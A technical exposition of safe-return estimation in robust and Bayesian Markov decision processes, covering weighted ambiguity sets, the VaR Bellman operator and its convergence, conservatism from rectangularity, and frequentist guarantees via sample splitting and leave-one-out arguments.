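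The bound is a crude forecast of the loss. With $\gamma = 0.9$ it multiplies the span by ten, and it uses the worst pair even if the policy never visits that pair. It is still useful because it shows that the quantity to minimize is the set's width along $\hat z$, not its volume.

To control the width, Behzadian and colleagues give each next state a weight:

$$\mathcal P_{s,a} = \Big\{\, p : \sum_i w_i\, |p_i - \bar p_i| \le \psi \,\Big\}, \qquad \sum_i w_i^2 = 1.$$

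A high weight makes it expensive for the adversary to change the probability of that state. Minimizing the span directly is hard, so they minimize an upper bound on it. For any number $\lambda$,

$$\beta_z \ \le\ 2\psi\, \max_i \frac{|z_i - \lambda|}{w_i}.$$

Subtracting $\lambda$ is allowed because probabilities sum to one, so a constant shift in all values cancels between $p_1$ and $p_2$. For a fixed $\lambda$ and $\psi$, the best weights make all the ratios equal:

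$$w_i = \frac{|z_i - \lambda|}{\sqrt{\sum_j (z_j - \lambda)^2}}.$$

The same reasoning, applied to sets that limit the largest weighted change instead of the sum, gives weights proportional to $|z_i - \lambda|^{1/3}$. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019), an earlier paper, derives the same formulas. It also shows that when all weights are equal, the best $\lambda$ for sets that limit the sum is the midpoint between the highest and lowest values, and for sets that limit the largest change it is the median.

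If five next states have values 1 to 5 and $\lambda = 3$, the weights are proportional to 2, 1, 0, 1 and 2. A given change in probability therefore uses the most of the adversary's budget $\psi$ at the extreme states, where errors matter most. The formula gives the middle state zero weight, but the theory requires positive weights, so an implementation needs a small minimum weight. For the same $\psi$, the bound on the span is 29% lower than with equal weights.

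### The single pass

The full procedure has four steps, followed by one solution of the robust MDP:

1. Solve the ordinary MDP with the posterior mean probabilities. The result is a provisional value function $v'$, which gives $z'_i = r_i + \gamma v'_i$ for each state and action.
2. Find the smallest radius for which the sets with equal weights form a credible region.
3. Compute the weights from $z'$. (The formula above does not need the radius from step 2, but a more elaborate optimization that the paper also offers does.)
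4. Find the smallest radius for which the sets with the new weights form a credible region.

The fourth step, recomputing the radius, makes the method safe. The rule that the squared weights sum to one is meant to keep the confidence level roughly constant as the weights change, but it comes from a linear approximation to a concentration inequality and does not guarantee that level. With the recomputed radius, the final set contains the true probabilities with the required confidence for any weights, so its robust return is a safe estimate.

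A wrong guess can therefore make the bound looser, but it remains safe. In the example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$, the mean estimates wrongly rank $b$ above $c$, which led RSVF's first pass to an unsafe value of 4.7 at $a$. Here the same mistake is harmless to safety because, with only two possible next states, the weighted ball is an interval whatever the weights are, and step 4 makes it wide enough to cover errors on both sides. If both posteriors are close to normal and the quantiles are at 10% and 90%, $b$ is worth about 3.4 and $a$ about 3.8. The value at $a$ is safe but well below the 4.3 that the posterior supports, because each interval also covers errors in the harmless direction.

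### The Dirichlet (10, 10, 1) example

Behzadian and colleagues illustrate the gain with the one-step problem that Lobo and colleagues later reused. Its rewards are 0.25, 0.25 and −1. At a required confidence of 80%, they report a guaranteed return of −0.06 with equal weights and 0.16 with weights proportional to (0.25, 0.25, 1).

The second figure is slightly too high to be right. The value at risk of the return is 0.153, and no 80% credible region can guarantee more. If one did, the return would exceed 0.153 by some margin with 80% probability, which contradicts the definition of value at risk. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) states the same fact for losses. The printed radius of 0.1 is also inconsistent with the reported returns, since both sets guarantee about 0.08 at that radius. A small posterior sample might explain part of the discrepancy.

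Integrating numerically over the exact posterior gives a more modest improvement, which depends heavily on $\lambda$:

| λ | Weights, up to scale | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| −1, the lowest value | (1, 1, 0) | −0.15 |
| −0.375, the midpoint | (1, 1, 1) | 0.00 |
| 0, as in the published example | (0.25, 0.25, 1) | 0.08 |
| 0.25, the median | (0, 0, 1) | 0.13 |

The midpoint, the recommended choice for this type of set, yields equal weights and no gain because every value is equally far from it. The published weights correspond to $\lambda = 0$. That choice is arbitrary, since adding 1 to every reward leaves the decision problem unchanged but makes $\lambda = 0$ correspond to the first row of the table. The median works best here because it leaves the adversary free to shift probability between the two good states, which are worth the same. Even so, the result stays below 0.153. A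 ball centred on the mean must also cover cases where the bad state is less likely than expected, which would only help the planner.

An incorrect provisional value function can weaken the guarantee more than a poor $\lambda$ can. Suppose state 1 is wrongly treated as the outlier, so that the weights are (1, 0.25, 0.25). Moving probability from state 2 to the bad state then adds little to the weighted distance. The guarantee is still a valid lower bound, but it drops to about −0.26, well below what equal weights give.

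A planner can protect against both problems by trying several values of $\lambda$, as well as equal weights, and reporting the highest return and its policy. Each choice gives a credible region after step 4. If the radii are exact, taking the best result does not weaken the guarantee, as with RSVF and its fallback.

### Whether to repeat the pass

The loss bound depends on the span along $\hat z$, which comes from the final robust value function, but step 3 minimizes the span along the provisional $z'$. An obvious remedy is to feed the robust value function back in as the new guess and repeat steps 3 and 4. The algorithm that Behzadian and colleagues published makes only one pass, although they describe it as optimizing the shape "iteratively". They acknowledge that it may miss the best set because it starts from the nominal value function. The 2019 version is not iterative either. Russel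 and colleagues state the circularity and then assume that a rough estimate of the robust value function is available.

Repeating the procedure would help most when the penalty for scarce data changes the order of the states' values. In the last example, if state 1 stands out in the nominal values and state 3 in the robust values, a second pass with the published choice of $\lambda$ raises the guarantee from −0.26 to 0.08. When the nominal and robust values differ mainly by a constant, a second pass will give almost the same weights as the first, provided that $\lambda$ shifts with the values.

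There is no proof that the returns rise from one pass to the next or that the weights converge. The formula minimizes an upper bound on the span at a fixed radius, but recalibrating the radius can increase it enough to cancel the gain. Two shapes could also alternate indefinitely, each producing the value function that leads to the other. Failing to terminate is a serious problem for RSVF because its intermediate answers carry no guarantee. Here every pass ends with a credible region and a safe estimate, so the planner can stop after two or three passes and keep the best result. Each extra pass requires solving one more robust MDP and computing a new radius for every state and action.

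## Recomputing the set at every step of value iteration

RSVF and the weighted credible regions both fix the ambiguity sets, solve the robust MDP and only then reconsider the sets. Lobo and colleagues instead renew the sets inside every update. Their VaR Bellman operator puts a quantile where the adversary's minimum used to be:

$$(T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v)(s) = \max_a\ \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha\big[\, r_{s,a} + \gamma\, \tilde p_{s,a}^{\mathsf T} v \,\big] = \max_a \big( r_{s,a} + \gamma\, g_{s,a}(v) \big).$$

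For each action, the planner computes the one-step return under every posterior sample and takes the low quantile. The highest of these quantiles becomes the state's new value. The second form follows because the reward and the discount factor are known constants, so they can be moved outside the quantile.

No ambiguity set appears in this formula, but there is one behind it. The lowest average over the half-space $H(v)$ is exactly $g(v)$, so

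$$(T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v)(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in H_{s,a}(v)} \big( r_{s,a} + \gamma\, p^{\mathsf T} v \big).$$

This is a robust Bellman update whose ambiguity set depends on the value function being updated. As the values change, so does the orientation of the half-spaces. Once the values converge, the half-spaces do too, and the final $v$ solves the robust MDP whose sets are exact for $v$. This $v$ and its sets form the self-consistent pair that applying each of the two separate maps once could not produce.

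If rewards depend on the next state, the half-space must use the vector $r + \gamma v$ instead of $v$. Lobo and colleagues define it with $v$ in their main text and with $r + \gamma v$ in their proof, and only the second version works. In their example, the three end states have value zero, and moving to them gives rewards of 0.25, 0.25 and −1. The average of $v$ is then zero under every probability vector, so the half-space defined with $v$ contains them all, and the adversary can put all the probability on the move with reward −1. The update would then give −1 instead of 0.15.

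### Why the updates converge

Iyengar's contraction proof assumes a fixed ambiguity set, so it does not cover this operator. Lobo and colleagues derive the contraction from two other properties.

The first is monotonicity. Suppose $u \le v$ in every state. Then the average of $u$ is no higher than the average of $v$ under every probability vector, so the average of $v$ is at least as likely to reach any given threshold. The quantile for $v$ is therefore at least as high as the quantile for $u$. Taking the best action preserves this order, so $T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, u \le T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v$.

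The second property is that adding a constant $c$ to the value of every state raises the update by $\gamma c$. Every average rises by $c$ because probabilities sum to one, so the quantile also rises by $c$, and the update multiplies this increase by $\gamma$.

Now let $u$ and $v$ differ by at most $c$ in any state, so that $u \le v + c$. Applying the operator to both sides gives

$$T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, u \ \le\ T_{\mathrm{VaR}}(v + c) = T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v + \gamma c,$$

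and the same holds with $u$ and $v$ exchanged. One update therefore shrinks the largest difference by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$. Repeated updates converge from any starting point to a unique fixed point, $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, show that the same two properties are enough for any risk measure. A planner could use the average of the worst outcomes, for instance, and still have a contraction.

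The example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$ now takes two lines:

$$v(b) = 10 \times 0.4 = 4, \qquad v(c) = 5,$$
$$v(a) = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\,4p + 5(1-p)\,] = \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha[\,5 - p\,] = 5 - 0.7 = 4.3.$$

The planner does not have to decide which direction of error is dangerous, because $5 - p$ is low when $p$ is high and the quantile reflects that. Starting from the misleading mean estimates causes no lasting error. The first update gives $a$ a value of 5.3 but also lowers $b$ to 4, and the second lowers $a$ to 4.3.

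### Rebuilding the half-spaces less often

The original loop, which solves the robust MDP completely before rebuilding the sets, also works with half-spaces. The following argument is derived here, not quoted from the papers.

Let $v_1$ be the solution for the half-spaces built from a guess $v_0$. These half-spaces are credible regions, so they are safe for every value function, and the robust update with them never exceeds $T_{\mathrm{VaR}}$. Therefore $v_1 \le T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v_1$, and by monotonicity $v_1 \le v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$.

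Next, the planner rebuilds the half-spaces for $v_1$. At $v_1$ the new robust update equals $T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v_1$, which is at least $v_1$, and further updates with the same sets can only raise the values. The new solution therefore satisfies

$$v_1 \ \le\ T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v_1 \ \le\ v_2 \ \le\ v_{\mathrm{VaR}}.$$

Each round gets at least as close to the fixed point as a single VaR update would. In the three-state example, the value for state $a$ is 4 after the first round and 4.3 after the second. Every intermediate answer is safe, so the planner can stop at any time. A wrong guess still gives a loose bound, but the next round improves it.

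### Why RSVF cannot give a higher value

At the same confidence per state-action pair, $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$ is at least as high in every state as anything RSVF can return. This too is a derivation, and it needs only RSVF's stopping test. If RSVF stops with the value function $\hat v$, the adversary's minimum of $p^{\mathsf T} \hat v$ is at most $g_{s,a}(\hat v)$ for every state and action. Multiply both by $\gamma$, add the reward and take the best action. The minimum becomes the robust update of $\hat v$, which is $\hat v$ itself, and the quantile becomes $T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, \hat v$. Applying the monotone operator again and again then gives

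$$\hat v \ \le\ T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, \hat v \ \le\ T_{\mathrm{VaR}}^2\, \hat v \ \le\ \cdots\ \longrightarrow\ v_{\mathrm{VaR}}.$$

The argument does not depend on the shape of the sets, so it also covers Gupta's sets and credible regions calibrated separately for each pair. Among all rectangular sets that are safe at their own robust value function, the half-spaces for $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$ give the highest guarantee.

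RSVF can match this guarantee, as when it returns 4.3 in the three-state example, but it can also return 1.5 there if the linear program picks a bad centre. The candidate list is unnecessary because it was meant to find sets that pass a test at the value function they produce, and computing $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$ already yields such sets. A planner who has the quantile routine that RSVF requires can drop the linear programs, the list and the cap on the number of rounds.

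A planner who wants explicit ambiguity sets, perhaps to use existing software, can construct them afterwards. For each state-action pair, the planner chooses one probability vector $q_{s,a}$ under which the mean value $q_{s,a}^{\mathsf T} v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$ equals the quantile. Such a vector always exists because the quantile lies between the lowest and highest values. The ordinary MDP with these transition probabilities has $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$ as its optimal value function, so this single pessimistic model can replace the adversary.

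The comparison is between guarantees, though, so the policy with the highest lower bound may not have the highest true return, or even the highest value at risk.

### The algorithm and its cost

VaR value iteration, as Lobo and colleagues present it, works as follows:

1. Draw $M$ transition models from the posterior and start with the value function $u_0 = 0$.
2. For every state and action, compute the one-step return under each of the $M$ models.
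3. Find the required quantile of these $M$ numbers. The Quickselect algorithm does this in linear time on average, without sorting the whole list.
4. Give each state the quantile of its best action and record that action.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until no value changes by more than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/\gamma$. The result is then within $\varepsilon$ of the fixed point for these samples.

If no reward exceeds $r_{\max}$ in size, the running time is

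$$O\!\left( S^2 A M\, \log_{1/\gamma} \frac{r_{\max}}{\varepsilon (1-\gamma)} \right).$$

For RiverSwim with 1,000 models, rewards of at most 1, $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, value iteration needs at most 66 updates of 72,000 multiplications each, or under five million multiplications in total. A single round of RSVF requires solving twelve linear programs and a robust MDP.

Early stopping is safe if value iteration starts from $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$ in every state, where $r_{\min}$ is the smallest reward. The first update cannot lower this function, so by monotonicity the values never fall. Every intermediate function $u_k$ then satisfies $u_k \le T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, u_k$, as the comparison lemma requires, so stopping early gives a looser but still valid bound. Starting from zero has the same advantage only if no reward is negative.

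### The shortcut for normal posteriors

If the posterior is normal, the planner can compute the update without sampling. With the posterior mean $\bar p$, the covariance $\Sigma$ and the one-step returns $w = r + \gamma v$, the update is

$$(T_{\mathrm{VaR}}\, v)(s) = \max_a \Big( \bar p^{\mathsf T} w - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) \sqrt{w^{\mathsf T} \Sigma\, w} \Big),$$

which is also the worst case over the normal-limit ellipsoid. Lobo and colleagues prove a related lower bound for sub-Gaussian posteriors, whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution. It replaces the factor $\Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)$ with $\sqrt{2 \ln(1/\alpha)}$. At $\alpha = 0.05/6$ the two factors are 2.39 and 3.09.

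Unlike the exact operator, the shortcut is not always monotone. The monotonicity proof relies on probabilities being non-negative, but a normal vector can have negative entries. Take the Dirichlet posterior (10, 10, 1) with $\alpha = 0.05$, no reward and the value function $(0, 0, 1)$. The exact quantile of the third probability is about 0.003, but the normal formula gives −0.027. Doubling the value of the third state lowers the estimate to −0.054, so the operator is not monotone here and the proof of convergence no longer applies.

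The planner can repair this by minimizing only over the vectors in the ellipsoid with no negative entries. These vectors form an ordinary fixed ambiguity set, so Iyengar's proof applies, but the closed formula no longer gives the minimum.

### The confidence level and the loss bound

Lobo and colleagues set $\alpha = \delta/S$ rather than RSVF's $\delta/(SA)$, because the comparison lemma concerns only the actions the policy takes. In one of their test problems, an inventory problem with 30 states and 30 actions, this raises the permitted risk per state at $\delta = 0.05$ from 0.0056% to 0.17%. For a normal posterior, that cuts the penalty by about a quarter. The larger $\alpha$ also widens the advantage over RSVF, because it means a higher quantile.

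Song, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs*, study the same operator with independent posteriors for all state-action pairs. Independence allows the slightly larger level $1 - (1-\delta)^{1/S}$. For six states at $\delta = 0.05$, the level is 0.851% instead of 0.833%, so the union bound itself adds very little conservatism in this case.

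The price of using the operator in place of the percentile criterion has an upper bound. Let $\rho^\star$ be the best value of the percentile criterion and $\hat\rho$ the average of $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$ over the starting states. For $\delta < 1/2$, Lobo and colleagues prove that

$$\rho^\star - \hat\rho \ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\, \max_{s,a} \Big( \mathrm{VaR}_{1 - \frac{1-\delta}{S}}\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^{\mathsf T} \hat w_{s,a}\big] - \mathrm{VaR}_{\frac{\delta}{S}}\big[\tilde p_{s,a}^{\mathsf T} \hat w_{s,a}\big] \Big),$$

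where $\hat w_{s,a} = r_{s,a} + \gamma v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$. The bound has the same form as the one for credible regions, with the gap between a high and a low quantile of the one-step return in place of the span. The low quantile is what the planner counted on, and the high one limits how much better the transitions could turn out.

With six states and $\delta = 0.05$, the bracket runs from the 0.8th to the 84th percentile, a width of about 3.4 standard deviations for a normal posterior. At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is about 34 standard deviations of the one-step return. This is far too crude to predict the actual loss, but it does show how the loss shrinks with more data. The standard deviations fall with the square root of the number of observations, so four times the data halves the bound.

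### What remains conservative

If only one transition under the policy is uncertain and the posterior is continuous, the operator's bound is the exact value at risk. The planner can set $\alpha = \delta$, because the other inequalities hold with certainty. With probability $\delta$, the uncertain average is at or below its quantile. The true update of $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$ is then nowhere higher than $v_{\mathrm{VaR}}$, so the true value function is nowhere higher either.

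The operator's guarantee can fall below the value at risk with only two uncertain transitions. In the three-state example, suppose both posteriors are close to normal and allow a 10% risk at each of $a$ and $b$, which gives 80% confidence overall. The true return from $a$ is $5 + p(10q - 5)$, and its value at risk at 80% confidence is about 4.86. The operator guarantees only 4.3, which the return exceeds with a probability of about 94%. The guarantee is this low because it is computed with unfavorable transition probabilities at both $a$ and $b$ at once.

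A large-sample calculation shows how this grows with the number of states. For a fixed policy, let $d_s$ be the expected discounted number of visits to state $s$, and $\tau_s$ the posterior standard deviation of the average next-state value there. An expansion that Song and colleagues prove implies that the operator lowers the return by approximately

$$\gamma\, \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/S) \sum_s d_s \tau_s .$$

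If the errors in different states are independent, they partly cancel in the true return, and the value at risk lies below the mean by only

$$\gamma\, \Phi^{-1}(1-\delta) \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_s d_s^2 \tau_s^2}\,.$$

When all states contribute equally, the ratio of the two penalties at $\delta = 0.05$ is as follows:

| Uncertain states | Factor from the stricter quantile | Factor from adding the penalties | Total |
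|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.46 | 2.45 | 3.6 |
| 50 | 1.88 | 7.07 | 13.3 |

Most of the excess comes from adding the penalties state by state. This results from rectangularity, which Lobo and colleagues name as the main limitation of their framework. The size of the excess depends on how the errors are correlated across states. If a humid climate makes every state of the machine wear faster than estimated, the errors do not cancel, and the excess comes only from the stricter quantile. If the same cause does harm in one state and good in another, the errors cancel even more than independent ones would, but the operator still subtracts a penalty for each state.

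The quantile is stricter because the proof guarantees the value of every state at once, while the percentile criterion concerns only the starting states. With plenty of data, the stricter quantile is unnecessary. The standard deviation of a sum never exceeds the sum of the standard deviations, so in the normal limit, using the level $\delta$ at every state would already make the starting value safe.

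With little data it would not. Suppose a process passes through two states, and the posterior gives each a 4% chance of having disastrous transition probabilities. At $\delta = 0.05$ neither quantile reflects the disaster, but the chance that at least one of the states has disastrous transition probabilities is 7.8%.

Using another operator of the same kind cannot close the gap. Benyamine and colleagues consider risk measures that depend only on the distribution of the return and never assign a lower value to a better return. They prove that if the true transition probabilities stay the same over time, only the worst case and the best case satisfy a Bellman equation in general. Even the average does not, as their example shows. A process with $\gamma = 1/2$ collects a reward of 1 and stays where it is with a probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Its mean return is 1.39, but one Bellman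 update changes this to 1.35.

The impossibility result does not apply to the VaR operator because the operator computes a different quantity, a quantile of an average of further quantiles. Benyamine and colleagues call this a nested risk measure and concede that such measures are harder to interpret. Here the nested value can be interpreted as a lower bound on the percentile criterion, by the comparison lemma.

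Other recent work abandons the state-by-state recursion. *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) applies a coherent risk measure to the posterior distribution of the whole objective and searches over policies directly. Under a coherent measure, the risk of a combination never exceeds the sum of the individual risks, which is not always true of value at risk. *Markov Decision Processes with Value-at-Risk Criterion* (2025) keeps value at risk as the objective and reduces it to a series of problems about probabilities that policy iteration can solve. However, it covers only risk from the randomness of the process itself, not from unknown transition probabilities.

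### Larger problems and neural networks

Song and colleagues extend the operator from a fixed dataset to an agent that collects data as it acts. Their algorithm starts with low quantiles, which make the agent cautious, and raises them as data accumulate, most for actions the agent has rarely tried. A high quantile makes an uncertain action look attractive, so the agent explores it. They prove that, for finite problems, the expected total shortfall against the optimal policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. They also test a version for continuous states, which the proofs do not cover.

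In large problems with a fixed dataset, researchers usually replace the posterior with an ensemble, a group of neural networks trained on the same data. They often subtract a penalty from the reward wherever the networks disagree. *MOBODY* (2025), for example, trains seven transition models and uses the reward $\hat r(s,a,s') - \beta\, u(s,a)$, where $u$ measures the ensemble's uncertainty and $\beta$ scales the penalty.

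Such a penalty does not depend on the value function, so it avoids the circular dependency but can also penalize harmless disagreement. In the example with rewards 0.25, 0.25 and −1, models may split probability very differently between the two good end states without any effect on the return, and a VaR update would not be affected by this disagreement. *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief* (2026) makes the related criticism that penalties at individual points do not account for how uncertain dynamics affect long-run reward. *VIPO* (2025) bases its penalty on inconsistency in the value function, which is closer to what the VaR operator measures.

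An ensemble version of the VaR update would compute the average next-state value under each network and take a low quantile. It would still converge if the planner could compute each update exactly. For any fixed collection of models that predict probability distributions, the quantile is monotone in the state values, and adding a constant to every value raises it by that constant, even if there are infinitely many states. But a neural network can only approximate the updated values, and the fitting step can undo the contraction.

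A weaker lower bound can still hold under this approximation, with the same kind of correction as for an unfinished run of RSVF. If the final value function exceeds its own VaR update by at most $\eta$ in every state, subtracting $\eta/(1-\gamma)$ from its value in every state restores a lower bound. In practice, the planner can check this condition only at a sample of states.

The confidence level is harder to preserve, because $\delta/S$ is zero with infinitely many states, and even a small problem needs a large ensemble. If seven networks were independent draws from the posterior, and the value function were chosen without looking at them, the true average would fall below all seven predictions with probability 1/8. Reducing this to the 0.83% that a six-state problem requires would take at least 119 networks.

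The networks are also not draws from a posterior. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a typical procedure, which trains 128 networks by maximum likelihood from random starting weights and keeps those that predict held-out transitions best. This procedure does not ensure that the networks' spread matches the real uncertainty. *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its penalty assumes models disagree where data are lacking and agree where data are sufficient.

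A planner with a large problem can still use the operator to find a cautious policy and get the guarantee separately. To get the guarantee, the planner draws several models, computes the policy's return under each one, holding the model fixed throughout, and takes a low quantile of the returns. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) points out that keeping one model for a whole episode preserves the dependence between steps, which drawing a new model at every step destroys. This procedure estimates the value at risk of the return itself, so it needs no division by the number of states. The models must represent the posterior well and must not have been used to choose the policy.

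## When the same data or samples are used twice

RSVF and VaR value iteration both use the same data to compute a value function $\hat v$ and then to certify it. This is valid for a Bayesian guarantee, which conditions on the data, so $\hat v$ is a constant. It is not valid for a frequentist guarantee, because $\hat v$ then changes with every dataset and its errors are correlated with the errors in the estimated transitions.

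Suppose the swimmer in RiverSwim happened to move forward from position 3 unusually often. The estimated probability of moving forward is then too high, and so is the estimated value of position 3. The values of positions 2 and 4 are also too high, because the swimmer can get back to position 3 from either. The update at position 3 averages these values using the estimated probabilities, so the same lucky moves inflate both the probability of moving forward and the values being averaged.

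A simple case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a state-action pair has twenty equally likely next states and the planner has 100 observed transitions. If the planner assigns the value 1 to ten states chosen in advance and 0 to the rest, its estimate of the average value is typically off by about 0.05, in either direction. If it instead assigns 1 to the states that appeared more than five times in the data, the estimate is too high by 0.17 on average. With 40 state-action pairs and $\delta = 0.05$, the usual bound for a fixed value function implies that the error should exceed 0.18 in at most 0.125% of datasets. When the values are chosen from the data in this way, the error exceeds 0.18 in almost a third of datasets. No real planner chooses its value function to maximize the overestimate, so the true effect is smaller, but the bound for a fixed $v$ can't be used to work out how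 much smaller.

Under the Bayesian guarantee, a safe return estimate fails with probability at most $\delta$ given each dataset. If the true probabilities are drawn from the prior, the estimate therefore also fails in at most a share $\delta$ of repeated draws of the true probabilities and the data. The failure rate can still exceed $\delta$ for some true probabilities if it is lower for others, so the guarantee may satisfy only someone who believes the prior.

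### The price of covering more value functions

A frequentist planner can allow for the changing value function by making the bound hold for many value functions at once. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average, shows what this costs. With $n$ observations of each pair, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$ for all $SA$ pairs and for $K$ value functions chosen in advance. The estimated average exceeds the true one by at most

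$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(SA/\delta) + \log K}{2n}}$$

as a fraction of the value range, the difference between the highest and lowest possible values. For $S = 20$, $A = 2$, $n = 100$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the first logarithm is 6.7, and one fixed value function gives the figure of 0.18.

There are infinitely many value functions, but an error bound that holds for all $2^S$ functions with only the values 0 and 1 also holds for every value function $v$ scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For each threshold $t$ between 0 and 1, let one of these functions be 1 in every state worth at least $t$ and 0 elsewhere. The average of these functions over all thresholds is $v$. Because the estimation error is linear in $v$, it can't be larger for $v$ than for the worst function in the average. With $K = 2^{20}$, the second logarithm is 13.9 and the bound rises to 0.32. This gives the standard L1 set that Petrik and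 Russell use as a baseline. Its radius is 0.64, so the adversary can move up to 0.32 of the probability.

A grid over all value functions gives a worse bound. Ten levels per state give $10^{20}$ functions and a bound of 0.51, before adding any allowance for rounding to the nearest grid point. With $m$ levels per state, $\log K = S \log m$, so the bound again contains a term linear in the number of states. Better proofs can't remove dependence on the number of states from a guarantee that covers every value function. In the example with equally likely next states, the average error of 0.17 is real, and it grows roughly with the square root of the number of states as long as there are many more observations than states.

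Knowing something about the shape of the value function helps much more. If the planner knows in advance how the states rank by value, as in inventory problems where more stock is never worse, only the thresholds along that ranking matter. There are fewer than $S$ thresholds, compared with $2^S$ subsets of states. Petrik and Russell use $K = S$, which gives an L1 radius of 0.44 and an error of 0.22.

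The paper's appendix states this result as a bound on the L1 distance itself, which is too strong. With twenty equally likely next states, the distance exceeds 0.44 in about 4% of datasets, more often than the stated 0.125%. The proof supports only the weaker claim that the ball gives a valid worst case for every value function with the known ranking. That is still enough, even though the ball contains the true probabilities less often than stated.

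The ranking must not come from the data. Petrik and Russell point out that the algorithm also has to enforce the ranking, for instance by building the value function from monotone features. In the example with states $a$, $b$ and $c$, a planner who took the ranking from the mean estimates would have put $b$ above $c$, but the robust values reverse that order.

### Separate data

The planner can also make the value function independent of the estimates by computing the two from different observations. It finds $\hat v$ and a policy from the first half of the data and estimates the one-step averages from the second half. Given the first half, $\hat v$ is fixed, so the bound with $K = 1$ applies. If $\hat v$ is too high in some state, the planner subtracts a constant from all the values, as after an unfinished run of RSVF. With 50 observations left per pair, the error bound is 0.26, which is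 better than 0.32 but worse than the monotone bound. Another drawback is that $\hat v$ comes from only half the data.

Behzadian and colleagues use concentration bounds for the frequentist version of their weighted sets that hold only when the weights don't depend on the data, so they advise optimizing the weights on one dataset and the radius on another. The final set is then a confidence region, which is safe for any value function it leads to.

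They then report that ignoring this advice and using one dataset for both purposes "empirically does compromise the percentile guarantees". A "not" is probably missing, since the sentence begins with "However", which would make no sense if the experiments supported the advice. The version with the AISTATS 2021 proceedings notice has the same wording. Even with the "not" restored, the sentence only describes some experimental results and doesn't extend the theorem to weights fitted on the same data.

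If a few shapes are enough, the planner can write down ten weight vectors in advance, divide $\delta$ by ten, and then choose among them with the full dataset. This adds only $\log 10 \approx 2.3$ to the logarithm in the bound.

Splitting requires much more data if every step of value iteration needs its own observations. The value function entering each step is then independent of the observations used in that step, which makes the proof easy. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, reducing the initial error by a factor of 100 takes 44 updates, so 100 observations per pair leave about two for each update. The error bound is then larger than the value range. Bringing it back to 0.18 would take about 6,900 observations per pair. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work on learning from fixed datasets assumed fresh samples at each iteration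 and therefore needed more data.

### Leaving one state out

Recent theory avoids this cost with a leave-one-out argument, which lets the planner use all the data in every iteration. The idea is that the observations from one state $s$ influence the values of all the other states only through a single number, the value of $s$ itself. The proof, as Chen and colleagues present it, has four steps:

1. Replace $s$ by a state that the process can never leave and that pays $(1-\gamma)u$ at every step, so that its total value is $u$.
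2. If $u$ equals the computed value of $s$, nothing changes for the other states, and the modified problem has the same value function as the original.
3. For any $u$ fixed in advance, the value function of the modified problem doesn't depend on the observations from $s$. A bound for a fixed value function therefore applies to it.
4. The right $u$ does depend on those observations, so make the bound hold for a grid of possible values of $u$. Changing $u$ by $\epsilon$ changes the value function by at most $\epsilon$ in any state, so the nearest grid point is good enough.

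The grid now covers one number instead of a whole value function. With 101 points across the value range, $\log K$ is 4.6 regardless of the number of states. The bound in the running example is 0.24, plus 0.01 for rounding.

| What the bound covers | $S = 20$ | $S = 200$ |
|---|---|---|
| One value function, fixed in advance | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| All value functions with a known ranking | 0.22 | 0.27 |
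| The computed value function, by leaving one state out | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| One value function computed from the other half of the data | 0.26 | 0.30 |
| All value functions | 0.32 | 0.86 |

The leave-one-out figures assume that observations from different states are independent, given the number of observations of each state-action pair, and that each state's update uses only that state's data. The VaR update meets the second condition if the prior treats states separately, but not if a hierarchical prior lets data from one state affect the update for another. For the figures to apply, its posterior quantile would also have to be replaced by a frequentist penalty, because the quantile carries no guarantee over repeated datasets.

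The argument works poorly for RSVF. The sets in every state depend on the candidate list, so the observations from $s$ affect the final result through the value of $s$ in every candidate, not only the last. Each round adds another number for the grid to cover. With three such numbers, $\log K$ is 13.8, about the same as for covering all value functions with twenty states. The last step of the proof may also fail, because a tiny change in a candidate can move the linear program's solution from one optimal centre to another.

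The argument works very well for pessimistic value iteration, the method that Chen and colleagues analyse. At every update, the method subtracts a penalty that increases with the variance of the current value function under the estimated transitions, so the penalty depends on the value function, as the half-spaces behind the VaR update do. Chen and colleagues prove that the final values are, with high probability, a lower bound on the true values of the computed policy, even though every iteration uses the same data. The final values are therefore a frequentist safe return estimate. The amount of data needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to $S$, apart from logarithmic factors and a measure of how well the data cover the optimal policy's choices. This amount matches the theoretical minimum up to logarithms and can be much less than is needed to estimate all $S^2A$ transition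 probabilities.

The proof of this result appeared earlier in *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022). *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL* (2025) applies the argument to problems without discounting, where total value can grow without limit. It uses several leave-one-out constructions to get error bounds that depend on the gap between the highest and lowest values.

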